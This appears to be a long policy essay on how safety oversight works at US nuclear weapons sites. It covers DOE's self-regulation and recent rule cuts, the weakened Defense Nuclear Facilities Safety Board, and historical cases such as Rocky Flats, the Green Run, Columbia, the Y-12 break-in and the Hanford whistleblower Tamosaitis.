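NNSA refused to delegate approvals for any of its 13 eligible projects. Its lawyers advised that these approvals are "inherently governmental functions", which only federal officials may carry out. Two parts of one department interpret the same authority very differently, which is odd, although the legal advice to NNSA fits the greater hazards at its sites.

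The Secretary also wanted fewer independent reviews, in which experts from outside the project examine its design, cost and progress. Officials understood this to exempt projects under $300 million from many of these reviews. For nuclear facilities, the reviews that could be dropped include one that checks whether the designers have built safety in from the start. As of March 2026 the department had paused the formal revision of its order, but NNSA had already received permission to limit some reviews to those required by law.

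Independent reviews can cause delays, and NNSA officials complained that some produced unclear or poorly coordinated advice. But GAO had earlier credited frequent reviews with helping the Office of Science manage its projects well. It is too early to know whether the changes will save money or let problems go undetected. The department has set no specific goals for the changes, so it may not be able to tell later either.

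### Rewriting the safety orders

In late 2025 and early 2026, the department also rewrote more than a dozen orders for a programme that aimed to have at least three experimental commercial reactors running by 4 July 2026. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had cut about 750 pages, leaving a third of the original length. The department had shown the new versions to the companies but not to the public. It has since published them, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

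The department said it was removing unnecessary rules "without jeopardizing safety". A shorter order may be clearer, so page counts don't show whether that is true. The more worrying changes in the new orders eliminate at least one key safety role, reduce record-keeping and raise the radiation dose that a worker can receive before an official accident investigation begins. Even if nobody is hurt as a result, the owner will learn about fewer mistakes. The orders apply to companies' experimental reactors, not the weapons sites, but the department is again overseeing work that it wants to finish quickly.

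The Department of Energy (2025) issued a separate oversight order for the same programme office in August 2025. One official, who also approves safety analyses, decides most exemption requests within 14 days. In January 2026 the department proposed to drop some approval requirements and industry standards from the worker safety rules for that office's contractors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026).

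A broader revision followed in August 2026, when the Department of Energy revised or cancelled about 58 directives for its laboratories, plants and sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). The department says the changes give scientists more time for their work while keeping strong protections for workers and the public. In its *Annual Directives Letter* (2026), the independent safety board (DNFSB) said it could not list the standards it would review in fiscal 2026 because the department had apparently changed how it handles revisions.

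Contracts are changing too. Fermilab's list shows that order 226.1B, which contains the six elements, was removed from its contract in August 2025. Another clause may still require the laboratory to check itself, so the removal doesn't prove that it has stopped. But an outsider who reads only the department's current orders can't tell which ones still bind a particular operator.

### The case against so much oversight

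Many people who know the weapons laboratories think they have suffered from too much checking. In 2014 the Augustine–Mies panel, which Congress had set up to study how the government runs the laboratories, called the relationship between NNSA and its operators "dysfunctional". It said that the oversight was costly and ineffective, and that the government policed individual transactions instead of judging overall results.

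The National Academies traced this to the early 1990s, when a long and highly publicised investigation examined whether the sites were following environmental, safety and security rules. The Cold War had just ended and people were questioning what the laboratories were for. Attention shifted from the mission to compliance, morale fell, and staff learned to avoid risks that they should have managed.

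Unnecessary forms take up time that technical staff could spend on their work, including the hazards in it. Workers who expect blame for any problem also have a reason not to mention one. The National Academies panel found that the operators' own managers had also imposed some of the burdensome requirements, perhaps in response to real or imagined pressure from NNSA. Of the 91 rules that NNSA listed as burdensome, only 14 concerned safety, while 33 concerned security.

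Relations had improved by 2020, especially among senior managers. Some laboratory staff described their field office as helpful, and both sides talked of a shared fate. But few of the staff the panel spoke to had found that NNSA's effort to limit unauthorised requests for information reduced their burden.

For more than a decade, the Kansas City plant had used ordinary federal, state and national standards in place of many of the department's own, apparently with success. Glauthier and colleagues had recommended extending this approach to other sites, but only for work that is neither nuclear nor highly hazardous. NNSA had not done so by 2020.

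### Whether the two complaints conflict

The Augustine–Mies panel would also have objected to much of what GAO found in 2026. When a field office declares a system "effective" without explaining why, it creates paperwork but learns very little. More such declarations would satisfy neither GAO nor the laboratories. An official who watches a difficult job and asks a good question may be more useful and less of a burden.

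The complaints lead to conflicting recommendations. GAO wants the contracts to include definitions, criteria and consequences, which a defensive field office could easily turn into another checklist. The National Academies panel wanted operators to have more trust and freedom, but that is hard to justify where a contractor has improperly closed 13 of 33 serious problems.

Neither side has shown how the amount of oversight affects the number of accidents. The National Academies panel relied heavily on conversations with people at the sites, who know the burden well but have an interest in reducing it. GAO's latest audit covers three cleanup contracts and no weapons laboratory. In 2007 GAO found that NNSA could not tell whether its safety efforts were working, partly because it mostly measured whether people had followed a process.

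The laboratories' safety record is a reason to be careful about relying on operators. GAO counted nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses at the three weapons laboratories between 2000 and 2007. It blamed lax attitudes, failure to fix known problems and weak federal oversight, including too little technical expertise in the field offices. At the time, NNSA was planning to rely more on operators' own controls, and GAO doubted that it could do so safely.

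The most sensible compromise is to vary the oversight with the hazard. An office building or an ordinary machine shop can follow the same standards as a private company, but a plutonium line needs federal experts who can watch the work and challenge the operator's analysis. The recent cuts do not follow this pattern well. Removing needless rules answers part of the laboratories' complaint, but losing nuclear engineers leaves the owner less able to use judgement in place of the rules.

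### When someone has to stop the work

Even good oversight achieves little if nobody will stop dangerous work. Every federal and contractor employee at Los Alamos has the right to stop work that is imminently dangerous. This right is useful when a worker can see the hazard, such as a torn glove, but less useful when the evidence of danger is spread across hundreds of records.

In 2023 N3B, the cleanup contractor at Los Alamos, discovered that its training and qualification programme had broken down at three nuclear facilities. People had been doing tasks they were not properly qualified for, including handling nuclear materials, and a co-worker might not have noticed anything wrong. The discovery led to a stop-work order, which delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days. Some less urgent jobs, such as groundskeeping, had to wait almost another month.

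That year, a review commissioned by the field office found that N3B had no effective way of identifying significant problems itself. Another review, requested by N3B's senior managers, found that staff generally saw the assurance system as an obstacle to their work. Yet the document that set N3B's fee for fiscal 2023 listed greater participation in the assurance system as a strength. The part of the fee that covered management, including self-checking, had been worth about $278,000 the year before, or roughly 0.1 per cent of N3B's average annual funding.

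N3B deserves some credit for finding the breakdown. The 90-day delay also shows that an owner can put safety ahead of schedule, at least in cleanup work.

Safety rules are harder to enforce when that means stopping plutonium work, because the military is waiting for the product. The Los Alamos plutonium facility stayed mostly closed for about four years from 2013 because the laboratory could not control the risks to workers. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Negligence* describes repeated safety lapses and delays to the testing and production of warheads. Accidental chain reactions were still a concern after the closure ended, as shown by the review that NNSA required Triad to conduct in 2018.

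The length of the closure is evidence that a stop can hold even when the owner badly wants the work done, but also that this stop came too late to avoid a large cost. Accidents and safety violations had contributed to earlier shutdowns at Los Alamos in 2004 and Livermore in 2005, which cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars in lost productivity.

The operator also loses money when work stops, and the closure contributed to the fee cut at Los Alamos in 2014. An owner has good reason not to pay for work that wasn't done, but an operator that expects to lose its fee will hesitate to stop. It may do better to accept a small risk this year and hope the problem never becomes serious. The contract could reduce that temptation by protecting part of the fee when an operator stops early and reports the problem itself. The owner would still need to withhold that money if the operator's neglect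 had caused the danger, because otherwise an operator could do poor work, stop, and still be paid.

### Signs that self-checking is failing

Repeated incidents are probably the easiest sign for an outsider to spot. In 2000, seven workers at Los Alamos received significant doses of radiation after the laboratory had failed to act properly on similar earlier accidents. At Idaho, the cleanup contractor recorded 15 radiological events in eight months from June 2024. Most happened during routine work, when people forgot their radiation badges or ignored marked boundaries. An Idaho official pointed out that the assurance system had worked, because it identified the trend, but had also failed, because it took 15 events to do so. An outsider should therefore ask how many times a problem occurred before anyone treated it as a pattern.

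The way a contractor grades its problems can also show that it is playing them down. N3B's review found that staff were reluctant to record problems and that managers pressed them to grade problems low. A low grade saves work because a serious problem requires a deeper analysis. Comparing the contractor's grades with the field office's would expose this, but at Idaho the contractor uses five levels and the field office three, which makes the grades hard to compare. Hanford's field office introduced common terms for its contractors in 2022 and says it can now compare them.

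A clean record at headquarters is weak evidence that a site is safe. The cleanup office's headquarters tracked 64 problems across all its sites in 2024 and 2025, none of them at Idaho. Headquarters officials didn't know about the 15 radiological events there, although the contractor and the field office said they had reported them. Headquarters also hadn't carried out its planned assessments of the field offices since 2020.

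Another warning sign is disagreement between contractor and federal staff about how well the assurance system works. In a March 2026 survey by a group of the department's contractors, 62 per cent of the 37 contractor staff who replied called their assurance systems effective, while 67 per cent of the 24 federal staff called them only "somewhat effective". So few replies are weak evidence about the whole department, but an outsider could ask both groups the same question at a single site.

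A sudden fall in reported problems is hard to interpret. The Hanford contractor identified 2,734 problems in fiscal 2024 and 1,908 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 30 per cent. The field office tracked 346 problems for the same contractor in the first year and 320 in the second, a drop of only 8 per cent, even though the office lost almost a third of its staff in the second year. The site may have become safer, or the contractor may have changed what it records. Someone would have to check a sample of the work itself to find out.

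## Giving an outside body power over both owner and operator

A field office can't protect anyone if the owner ignores what it finds. At the Rocky Flats plutonium plant, the Energy Department knew a good deal about the dangers and still paid the operator, Rockwell International, well. GAO reported in October 1988 that the department had carried out three safety appraisals since 1986 and made 230 recommendations, many of them about weak protection against radiation and fire. In fiscal years 1986 to 1988, the department paid Rockwell $26.8 million in award fees, about 84 per cent of the available money according to the audit abstract *DOE'S award fees at Rocky Flats*. According to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats* (1989), officials played down safety problems and gave more weight to production when evaluating Rockwell, and headquarters neither reviewed nor approved the evaluations.

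### The raid on Rocky Flats

In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant, its first raid on a federal facility, according to High Country News. In March 1992 Rockwell agreed to plead guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under hazardous waste and clean water laws, and to pay $18.5 million. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the charges included storing solidified toxic and radioactive waste in leaky boxes and discharging waste through the sewage plant, which could have contaminated nearby drinking-water reservoirs.

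The fine was about 69 per cent of the award fees Rockwell had earned in those three years. A trial might have cost the company even less. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the judge, Sherman Finesilver, noted that the indemnity clauses in Rockwell's contract could have left taxpayers to pay any fine after a conviction.

Rockwell argued that the government had condoned its conduct, because until June 1989 the Justice Department had supported the Energy Department's position that environmental laws did not apply to vital processes at the plant. If that is right, the government prosecuted a company for following the government's own reading of the law. This is a fair complaint about the prosecution, but it doesn't change the fact that the boxes leaked.

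Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) blamed both the department and Rockwell. It accused the department of failing to stress environmental compliance, ignoring evidence of problems and preventing independent authorities from inspecting the plant. It also concluded that Rockwell had controlled the department by controlling what its officials learned about conditions there. The Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released* reports that jurors wanted to indict three department officials and five Rockwell employees. The US attorney said there was too little evidence, and no trial ever tested the accusations.

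Representative Howard Wolpe, who led a congressional inquiry into the plea deal, objected that the department had directed Rockwell's work but faced no penalty (Los Angeles Times, 1992). His subcommittee concluded that prosecutors had settled too quickly (The Christian Science Monitor, *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*). The Justice Department replied in 1994 that it had not handled the case perfectly but had used its discretion properly and without political influence (Los Angeles Times, *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*). Rockwell later tried to undo the agreement, but a federal appeals court refused to let it (Los Angeles Times, *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*).

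No court decided whether the department had condoned crimes. But whatever its officials knew about the waste, the department was a poor final judge of safety, because it made 230 safety recommendations and then paid out most of the award fee. In October 1992 Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous waste laws but did not cover nuclear safety.

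### Advice or a licence

There are three main ways to divide authority over safety at a site the state owns.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether work is safe enough | If the owner disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The owner | Its view prevails | Energy Department rules at the weapons sites |
| Advisory board | The owner, after receiving advice | It must explain itself but can carry on | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
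| Licensing regulator | The regulator | It must comply, appeal or get the law changed | Nuclear Regulatory Commission at commercial reactors |

The Energy Department still describes itself as "regulator and owner" of its nuclear weapons facilities (Department of Energy, 2026). Self-regulation keeps secrets among fewer people and makes one official responsible for both the work and its hazards. But that official may also have promised a delivery date, which would give them a reason to put the schedule ahead of safety.

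An advisory board adds expert criticism while leaving the government in charge of its weapons. Its influence depends on public disagreement embarrassing the owner, and on the owner not interfering with the board. The citizens' advisory board at Hanford lost much of its independence in August 2026, when the Department of Energy stopped letting local groups nominate members and left the choice to federal officials, according to Cary, in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The department said this would give people living near the site more of a voice.

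A licensing regulator can refuse permission without persuading anyone. But it has to know enough about secret and unusual work to use that power well, and a mistaken refusal could hold up a national programme.

### How the safety board works

Congress chose an advisory board for the weapons sites, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). It created the board in 1988, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made people doubt that the department could police itself. The board has seats for five experts, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. About 110 staff support them and monitor roughly 100 facilities, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Inspectors live near five of the sites and publish weekly reports.

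The board can hold hearings, summon witnesses and demand reports from the department, but it cannot issue licences, impose fines or close a building. Its strongest power is to make a formal recommendation, which it publishes for comment and which the Secretary of Energy must accept or reject in writing. If the Secretary accepts, he or she must write a plan and carry it out within a year, or explain the delay to Congress. The Secretary must also report any rejection to Congress.

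The board's Recommendation 2019-1 led to safety improvements at the Pantex warhead plant, where the safety analysis had not properly controlled some possible accidents. NNSA replaced ceilings that could have dropped debris onto nuclear explosives and added safeguards against accidental detonation, according to DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The board closed the recommendation in January 2025, although it still wanted more work on one type of bomb.

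A letter from the board is sometimes enough to get a hazard fixed. The board's staff found that new sprinkler systems at Pantex used cast-iron fittings, which can break in an earthquake. After the staff asked about other projects, NNSA discovered the same fittings in the design for the future pit plant at Savannah River, and the contractors removed them from the design before installation. Malone reports in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the board also helped to change the design of a waste treatment plant at Hanford in 2010 and 2011, after whistleblowers had called it unsafe.

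The department can also reject the board's recommendations, as it did with Recommendation 2019-2, on protecting workers from an accident at Savannah River's tritium facilities. The board responded by requiring a yearly progress report, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

### A board with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs three members for a quorum. It had no quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost its quorum again in January 2025 when the chair's term ended. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left on 18 October 2025, so the only member is now Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

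By law, the board loses its main powers after a year without a quorum, and since January 2026 it has been unable to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its recommendations were never binding, but the Secretary had to answer them in public, which ordinary advice doesn't require. The most recent one, from January 2024, concerned radioactive cargo at Los Alamos, where the operator had not analysed what would happen if a lorry went off a cliff.

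Inspections continue. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff the authority to demand reports from the department (DNFSB's *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure* (2025)). During a government shutdown in fiscal 2026, the department sent home most of NNSA's federal workforce, but contractors continued nuclear work and the board's staff kept monitoring it, according to DNFSB (2026).

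But the department has become much less cooperative. In fiscal 2025 it gave the board more than 3,000 documents, and in July 2025 DNFSB (2025) told Congress there had been no refusals in the first half of the year. A year later DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months, along with many unanswered requests, and called the problems the worst in the board's history. NNSA had shut the board's staff out of a regular call about safety and operations. It had also withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex.

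Board staff wanted to review the safety of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, because a stray current could be dangerous. After taking part in two meetings, NNSA paused its support in March 2026 while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction, and the review stopped altogether.

The department's case rests on a memorandum of 10 March 2026 to its field offices, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of protest. Senior officials wrote that the board only advises, that it may review only the standards in force, and that it has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves. They told staff not to hand over draft rules and to send doubtful requests to headquarters.

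The officials have a point about jurisdiction, because the law excludes weapon safety and buildings that are not defence nuclear facilities. But the board has the better argument about access. The law entitles the board to whatever access it "considers necessary", including access to information about weapons. Congress strengthened these rights in its 2020 defence act after the department tried similar restrictions in 2018. If the owner decides what is relevant before the board has seen it, the board can review only the hazards that the owner already recognises.

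The dispute had not ended by late 2026. On 23 November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the continuing restrictions at the Nevada site. Earlier that month, the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, criticised the White House for not nominating enough members in its briefing *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

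There is no clear sign yet of more accidents, and a GAO official told Malone in October 2025 that the auditors had seen no evidence of safety getting worse without a quorum. This is weak reassurance, because severe accidents are rare and the worst restrictions came later. The department has also made the kind of choice an owner in a hurry would make. In one of its last reviews before falling to a single member, the board found that the department was putting new capabilities at the Los Alamos plutonium building ahead of safety-related repairs (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

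### The licensing plan that stalled

The government came close to giving these sites an outside regulator in the 1990s. An advisory committee to the department recommended in *Improving Regulation of Safety at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (1995) that outside agencies regulate almost every aspect of safety there. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary endorsed the idea in December 1996 and proposed to transfer nuclear safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in stages, with the weapons sites last.

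The department and the commission then agreed to test outside regulation. Commission staff, who had no legal power during the trials, examined three sites as if for a licence: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a storage pool for spent reactor fuel at Savannah River. The commission concluded that it could regulate such facilities with few changes to the buildings or procedures.

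In 1999, under a new Secretary, Bill Richardson, the department reached the opposite conclusion, that the benefits did not justify the cost and disruption. The safety board had also advised Congress against outside regulation of the defence facilities, where the commission would have taken over much of the board's role.

Some of the difficulties were real. If the operator held the licence, the owner would need the regulator's approval to replace it. If the department held the licence, one federal agency would have to enforce the law against another. Many old buildings would have needed expensive work to meet modern standards. None of the three trials covered the hardest cases, which were assembling warheads and making pits.

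In March 1997 the commission took over regulation of two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio that the department owned and a company leased, so government ownership did not rule out outside regulation. The plan for the other sites failed mainly because the department changed its mind and nobody else was able or willing to insist on it.

### A licence for the bomb factory

AWE, which makes British warheads and now belongs to the Ministry of Defence, needs a nuclear site licence for its factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield, as a commercial nuclear power station does. Both sites have been licensed since 1997. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the ministry, attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, and one of them allows it to order an operation to shut down.

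The regulator has used its powers against AWE. In 2012, after AWE found corroded steelwork in a uranium building at Aldermaston and stopped work there, the regulator served a legal notice requiring improvements. In 2018 a court fined AWE £1 million in a case the regulator brought over an electrical accident that could have killed a worker.

The British arrangement has limits. The regulator doesn't assess warhead design, which the ministry oversees through its own regulator. Taxpayers ultimately bear any fine on a state-owned company. A licence doesn't guarantee good performance either, and the regulator kept AWE's sites under closer than normal supervision for years. Even so, Britain has maintained a nuclear deterrent for nearly three decades while an outside body had the power to stop work at the factories. This is good evidence that secrecy and urgency don't rule out such oversight.

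### Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a test of the same idea outside nuclear programmes. A piece of insulating foam hit and damaged the shuttle's wing during launch in January 2003. Hot gas entered the wing through the damage when Columbia returned on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

United Space Alliance, a private joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had run most daily shuttle operations for NASA since 1996. The contract let the company keep 35 per cent of any savings, but it had to pass safety "gates" before it could earn a performance fee. This requirement resembles the Energy Department's conditional fee, and readers of the earlier sections might expect that the cost incentive caused the accident.

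The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mostly blamed NASA. Its *Report* (2003) gave the agency's culture and organisation as much weight as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors wanted pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but NASA managers did not obtain them. Foam had hit shuttles many times before without disaster, so managers treated it as a maintenance problem. In effect, they expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove it was safe.

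The schedule made this worse. NASA had promised to launch a key part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The investigators found that pressure to meet the deadline had begun to influence decisions. NASA had set the deadline itself, so replacing the contractor with civil servants would not have removed it.

Contracting did contribute. NASA had cut its own technical staff and moved from inspecting work directly to reviewing the contractor's information about it, so fewer people at the agency could recognise a problem. The investigators treated this as a failure by NASA to remain a competent owner and did not conclude that private operation was unsafe in itself.

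The investigators especially criticised the safety staff's lack of independence. The shuttle programme funded the safety officers who were supposed to check it. The investigators recommended a separate technical authority that would control safety requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

This authority would still have been part of NASA, so the report is stronger evidence for separating safety decisions from the programme than for having an outside regulator. But it also shows how little an outside body can do when it can only advise. NASA's outside safety panel, created in the late 1960s after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, had no power to stop a launch. All its members resigned in September 2003.

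### Too many inspectors?

Critics of the safety board say the sites already have more reviewers than they can handle. A 1995 task force complained that the department's headquarters, its field offices, the safety board, Congress's auditors, environmental regulators and the states all carried out audits, and that each thought its own was the most important. The National Research Council, which collected these complaints, also cites a 1997 study that found no formal way to settle disagreements between reviewers. A later commission listed 116 reviews of Livermore's weapons directorate, including 35 safety inspections or similar checks and 38 programme reviews run by NNSA's own headquarters.

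This is a good argument for having fewer reviewers, but not necessarily for removing the outside one. The laboratories' own contractors proposed in 2009 that the department stop overseeing anything another regulator already covered. A licensing regulator could reduce duplication in this way because its decision would be final. It is more wasteful to add an adviser while the owner still checks everything itself.

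A second complaint is that the board's advice costs too much. Critics said in 2005 that its recommendations had become requirements in practice, without any comparison of costs and benefits. This was more of a problem then, because the law now requires the board to assess the risk and the technical and economic feasibility of what it recommends, and the Secretary can reject a recommendation because of its cost. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Malone that rejecting a recommendation for that reason was acceptable, but that the expense was no reason to weaken the board.

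Delay is a harder objection to dismiss, because recommendations can slow work and reduce the operator's bonus, as Bawden acknowledged. But finding a fault early can also save time, as it did with the cast-iron fittings. The board asked for $45 million for fiscal 2027, about 0.14 per cent of NNSA's request, so avoiding a single shutdown of a major plant could cover its budget for years. Nobody has added up the delays and savings across all the board's work.

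The most serious objection to a licensing regulator is that it belongs to the same government as the owner. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who had spoken publicly about the importance of its independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that at a meeting that summer, an official now in charge of nuclear policy law at the Energy Department told colleagues to assume the commission would do whatever they told it to. By March 2026, more than 400 people had left the commission, with heavy losses among its reactor and materials safety teams. If Congress put the weapons sites under the commission now, their regulator would have the legal power to stop work, but fewer experienced people to judge when to use it and less protection for those who did.

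## Keeping secrets without hiding hazards

An outside body can stop dangerous work only if it knows about the danger. At a weapons site, the warning has to come from an organisation designed to keep information secret. The site handles three kinds of information, which need different rules.

| Information | Who should receive it | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| State secrets, such as warhead designs and guard positions | Cleared people who need them for their work | Classification, clearances, need-to-know |
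| Hazards | Anyone who can remove the danger or avoid it, including neighbours | Incident reports, protection for employees who speak up |
| The operator's commercial knowledge | The owner, and sometimes a later operator | Data rights, conflict-of-interest rules |

A single report about a leak on a plutonium line might reveal a secret production rate, a danger to workers and a process that the company developed elsewhere. It is easy to restrict the whole report when only the production rate needs protection.

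### The rules for each kind

The Atomic Energy Act sets out a separate class of secret called *Restricted Data*. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of their nuclear materials and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information. Restricted Data is secret from the start, even if a private company's employee produces it, whereas most other secrets become classified when an official decides that releasing them would harm national security.

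A *clearance* is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust someone with secrets. The Energy Department's Q clearance gives access to the most sensitive nuclear information and its L clearance to less sensitive material. The holder also needs a job-related reason to see a particular document, a condition called *need-to-know*. This limits what one spy can steal, but a safety engineer who doesn't know a document exists can't ask for it.

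President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. The rule is hard to enforce, because few people without access to the information can tell when an official has broken it.

The operator grades accidents and near misses by seriousness, notifies the field office and enters them in a departmental database so that other sites can learn from them. It can usually describe the hazard openly and put any secret details in a classified annex. But because the department's fee clause penalises lost secrets more heavily than unreported accidents, a manager who is unsure whether a safety report contains a secret may delay filing it.

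Rights to commercial knowledge depend mostly on who paid for it. Under the department's usual laboratory terms, the government has broad rights to data that the operator first produces under the contract. The operator can restrict data it developed at its own expense, but the government normally gets a licence to use any of that data the site depends on. Conflict-of-interest rules bar an operator from judging its own company's products or using privileged information to beat competitors. Some information is both a state secret and a commercial asset, as the trained weights of a state-owned AI model would be.

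### The Green Run

In 1949 a secret intelligence test at Hanford exposed the public to a danger nobody told them about. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to know whether aircraft could detect gases from a Soviet plutonium plant. Flights over Hanford had lost track of the site's own gases within two miles, partly because the site had become better at containing them. In October the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, then Hanford's operator, agreed to release more gas, according to ACHRE, a presidential committee on human radiation experiments.

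Hanford normally let used fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that most of the radioactive iodine could decay. For the Green Run test, it waited only 16 days. The amount of iodine-131 halves every eight days, so the fuel contained about 600 times as much as it would have after 90 days. The plant also ran without the scrubbers that normally removed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine from its exhaust.

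On the night of 2 December and the following morning, Hanford released about 7,800 curies of iodine, almost twice the prediction, as GAO reported in 1993. A later estimate put the release at about 11,000 curies. The weather was worse than planned, and the cloud lingered near the site for several days. Some vegetation had up to 400 times the concentration of iodine then considered permissible as a permanent level. The iodine reached vegetation as far south as Klamath Falls, Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*.

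The three organisations that planned the release and Hanford's radiation safety staff knew about it, but residents and farmers did not. The people in charge later disagreed about who had accepted the weather conditions for the release. One contractor official told GAO that the contractor's staff had made the decision, while another said the Air Force had gone ahead against the commission's wishes.

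Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel negligible but wrote that the radiation safety staff would resist another such test. Nobody there yet knew that people, especially children, would receive most of their dose through milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Jack Healy, who remembered giving the go-ahead, later said Parker would have objected strongly if he had known. Telling the public would have allowed people to stay indoors or change what they ate, though it would not have supplied the missing science.

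Information about the test remained classified until 1986. After requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the government released most of the test report in 1989, nearly 40 years after the event. The Air Force still kept several passages secret in 1993.

The Green Run probably did limited harm and was a small part of Hanford's iodine pollution. Between 1944 and 1947, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine while making plutonium, over 80 times as much as in the Green Run. It also kept that pollution secret from its neighbours. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist, disguised as an Agriculture Department specialist, to local farms so that he could measure iodine in the animals without telling their owners. During the war, General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, had refused DuPont's proposal for a practice evacuation because he thought it would destroy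 the project's security.

ACHRE accepted that the Air Force had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, since the Soviet Union could have used the information to conceal its plants. But hiding an activity's purpose is different from hiding its risk to people. The government announced many atomic bomb tests, for example, without disclosing the bombs' designs. The committee could not say whether a public warning at Hanford would have revealed too much.

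Secrecy also protected the commission from lawsuits. Mark Goodman, who studied the releases, writes that the commission's insurance branch gained a formal role in declassification to protect the agency and its officials from legal liability. An owner that has promised to pay for accidents has the same motive, because every disclosure could lead to a claim. ACHRE was not certain that modern environmental law would prevent another Green Run, because it found that secrecy can undermine the public reviews the law requires.

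### The break-in at Y-12

A weapons site does need to keep some information secret. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores the plant's highly enriched uranium, painted slogans and splashed blood on its outside walls, and hammered on them. An armed group that got that far could have done much worse.

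The Energy Department's inspector general found that several layers of security had failed. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. The alarm system had produced so many false alarms that guards had become used to them. Guards inside the building heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance workers.

Anyone planning an attack would have wanted to know about the broken camera, which is a strong reason to keep a current weakness secret until someone has repaired it. But secrecy did nothing to get the camera repaired. People who were entitled to know about the fault already knew, and had left it unrepaired for months. A classified list of faults needs repair dates and an official outside the responsible team to check them.

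The way NNSA had divided the work made this harder. B&W Y-12 ran the plant and maintained the cameras and alarms. A different company, WSI, supplied the guards under its own contract with the agency. The guards therefore had to work around faults in equipment that their employer did not maintain. Federal officials had also relied too heavily on the contractors' own assurance systems, and some believed that this policy prevented them from intervening.

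NNSA moved the guard contract under B&W Y-12, which then ended WSI's contract. NNSA also cut B&W Y-12's fee. In January 2013 the agency chose another group, Consolidated Nuclear Security, to run both Y-12 and Pantex. The competition had begun before the break-in, so B&W's loss of the contract was not simply a punishment. Putting the guards and their equipment under one company made responsibility clearer, but it left the owner with one fewer independent source of information about the site.

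Soon after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a security test in a patrol vehicle before guards were due to take the test. Inspectors need secrecy too, because an operator that knows the questions in advance can pass without fixing anything.

### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing tanks

The best-known recent case of an employee reporting a hazard at one of these sites involved no major state secret. The employee, Walter Tamosaitis, managed research and technology for URS, the main subcontractor on a Hanford plant meant to turn radioactive tank waste into glass. Bechtel was designing and building the plant for the Energy Department.

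Tamosaitis worried about how the plant would stir the waste. The design relied on pulse-jet mixers, which use compressed air to draw waste into tubes and push it out again. If they stirred too weakly, plutonium particles could settle at the bottom of a tank and start a chain reaction, or trapped hydrogen could explode. Some tanks would sit in sealed rooms that nobody could enter once the plant was running, so a mistake would be extremely hard to correct.

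Bechtel had until the end of June 2010 to close the mixing question, and part of its fee depended on meeting the deadline. Tamosaitis thought important questions remained open, and on 1 July he brought a list of about 50 concerns to a project meeting. The next day URS removed him from the project. He kept his salary but ended up in a basement office with little to do. URS denied retaliating and said it had moved him because of an email that offended outside consultants.

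Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which still had its full powers. Its investigators interviewed 45 people and examined about 30,000 pages. In June 2011 the board concluded that the project had discouraged technical dissent and that removing him had sent a strong message to his colleagues. The Secretary of Energy accepted the board's recommendation to improve the safety culture, although the department disputed some of its findings. The department's own review in early 2012 also found that many people on the project were reluctant to raise concerns.

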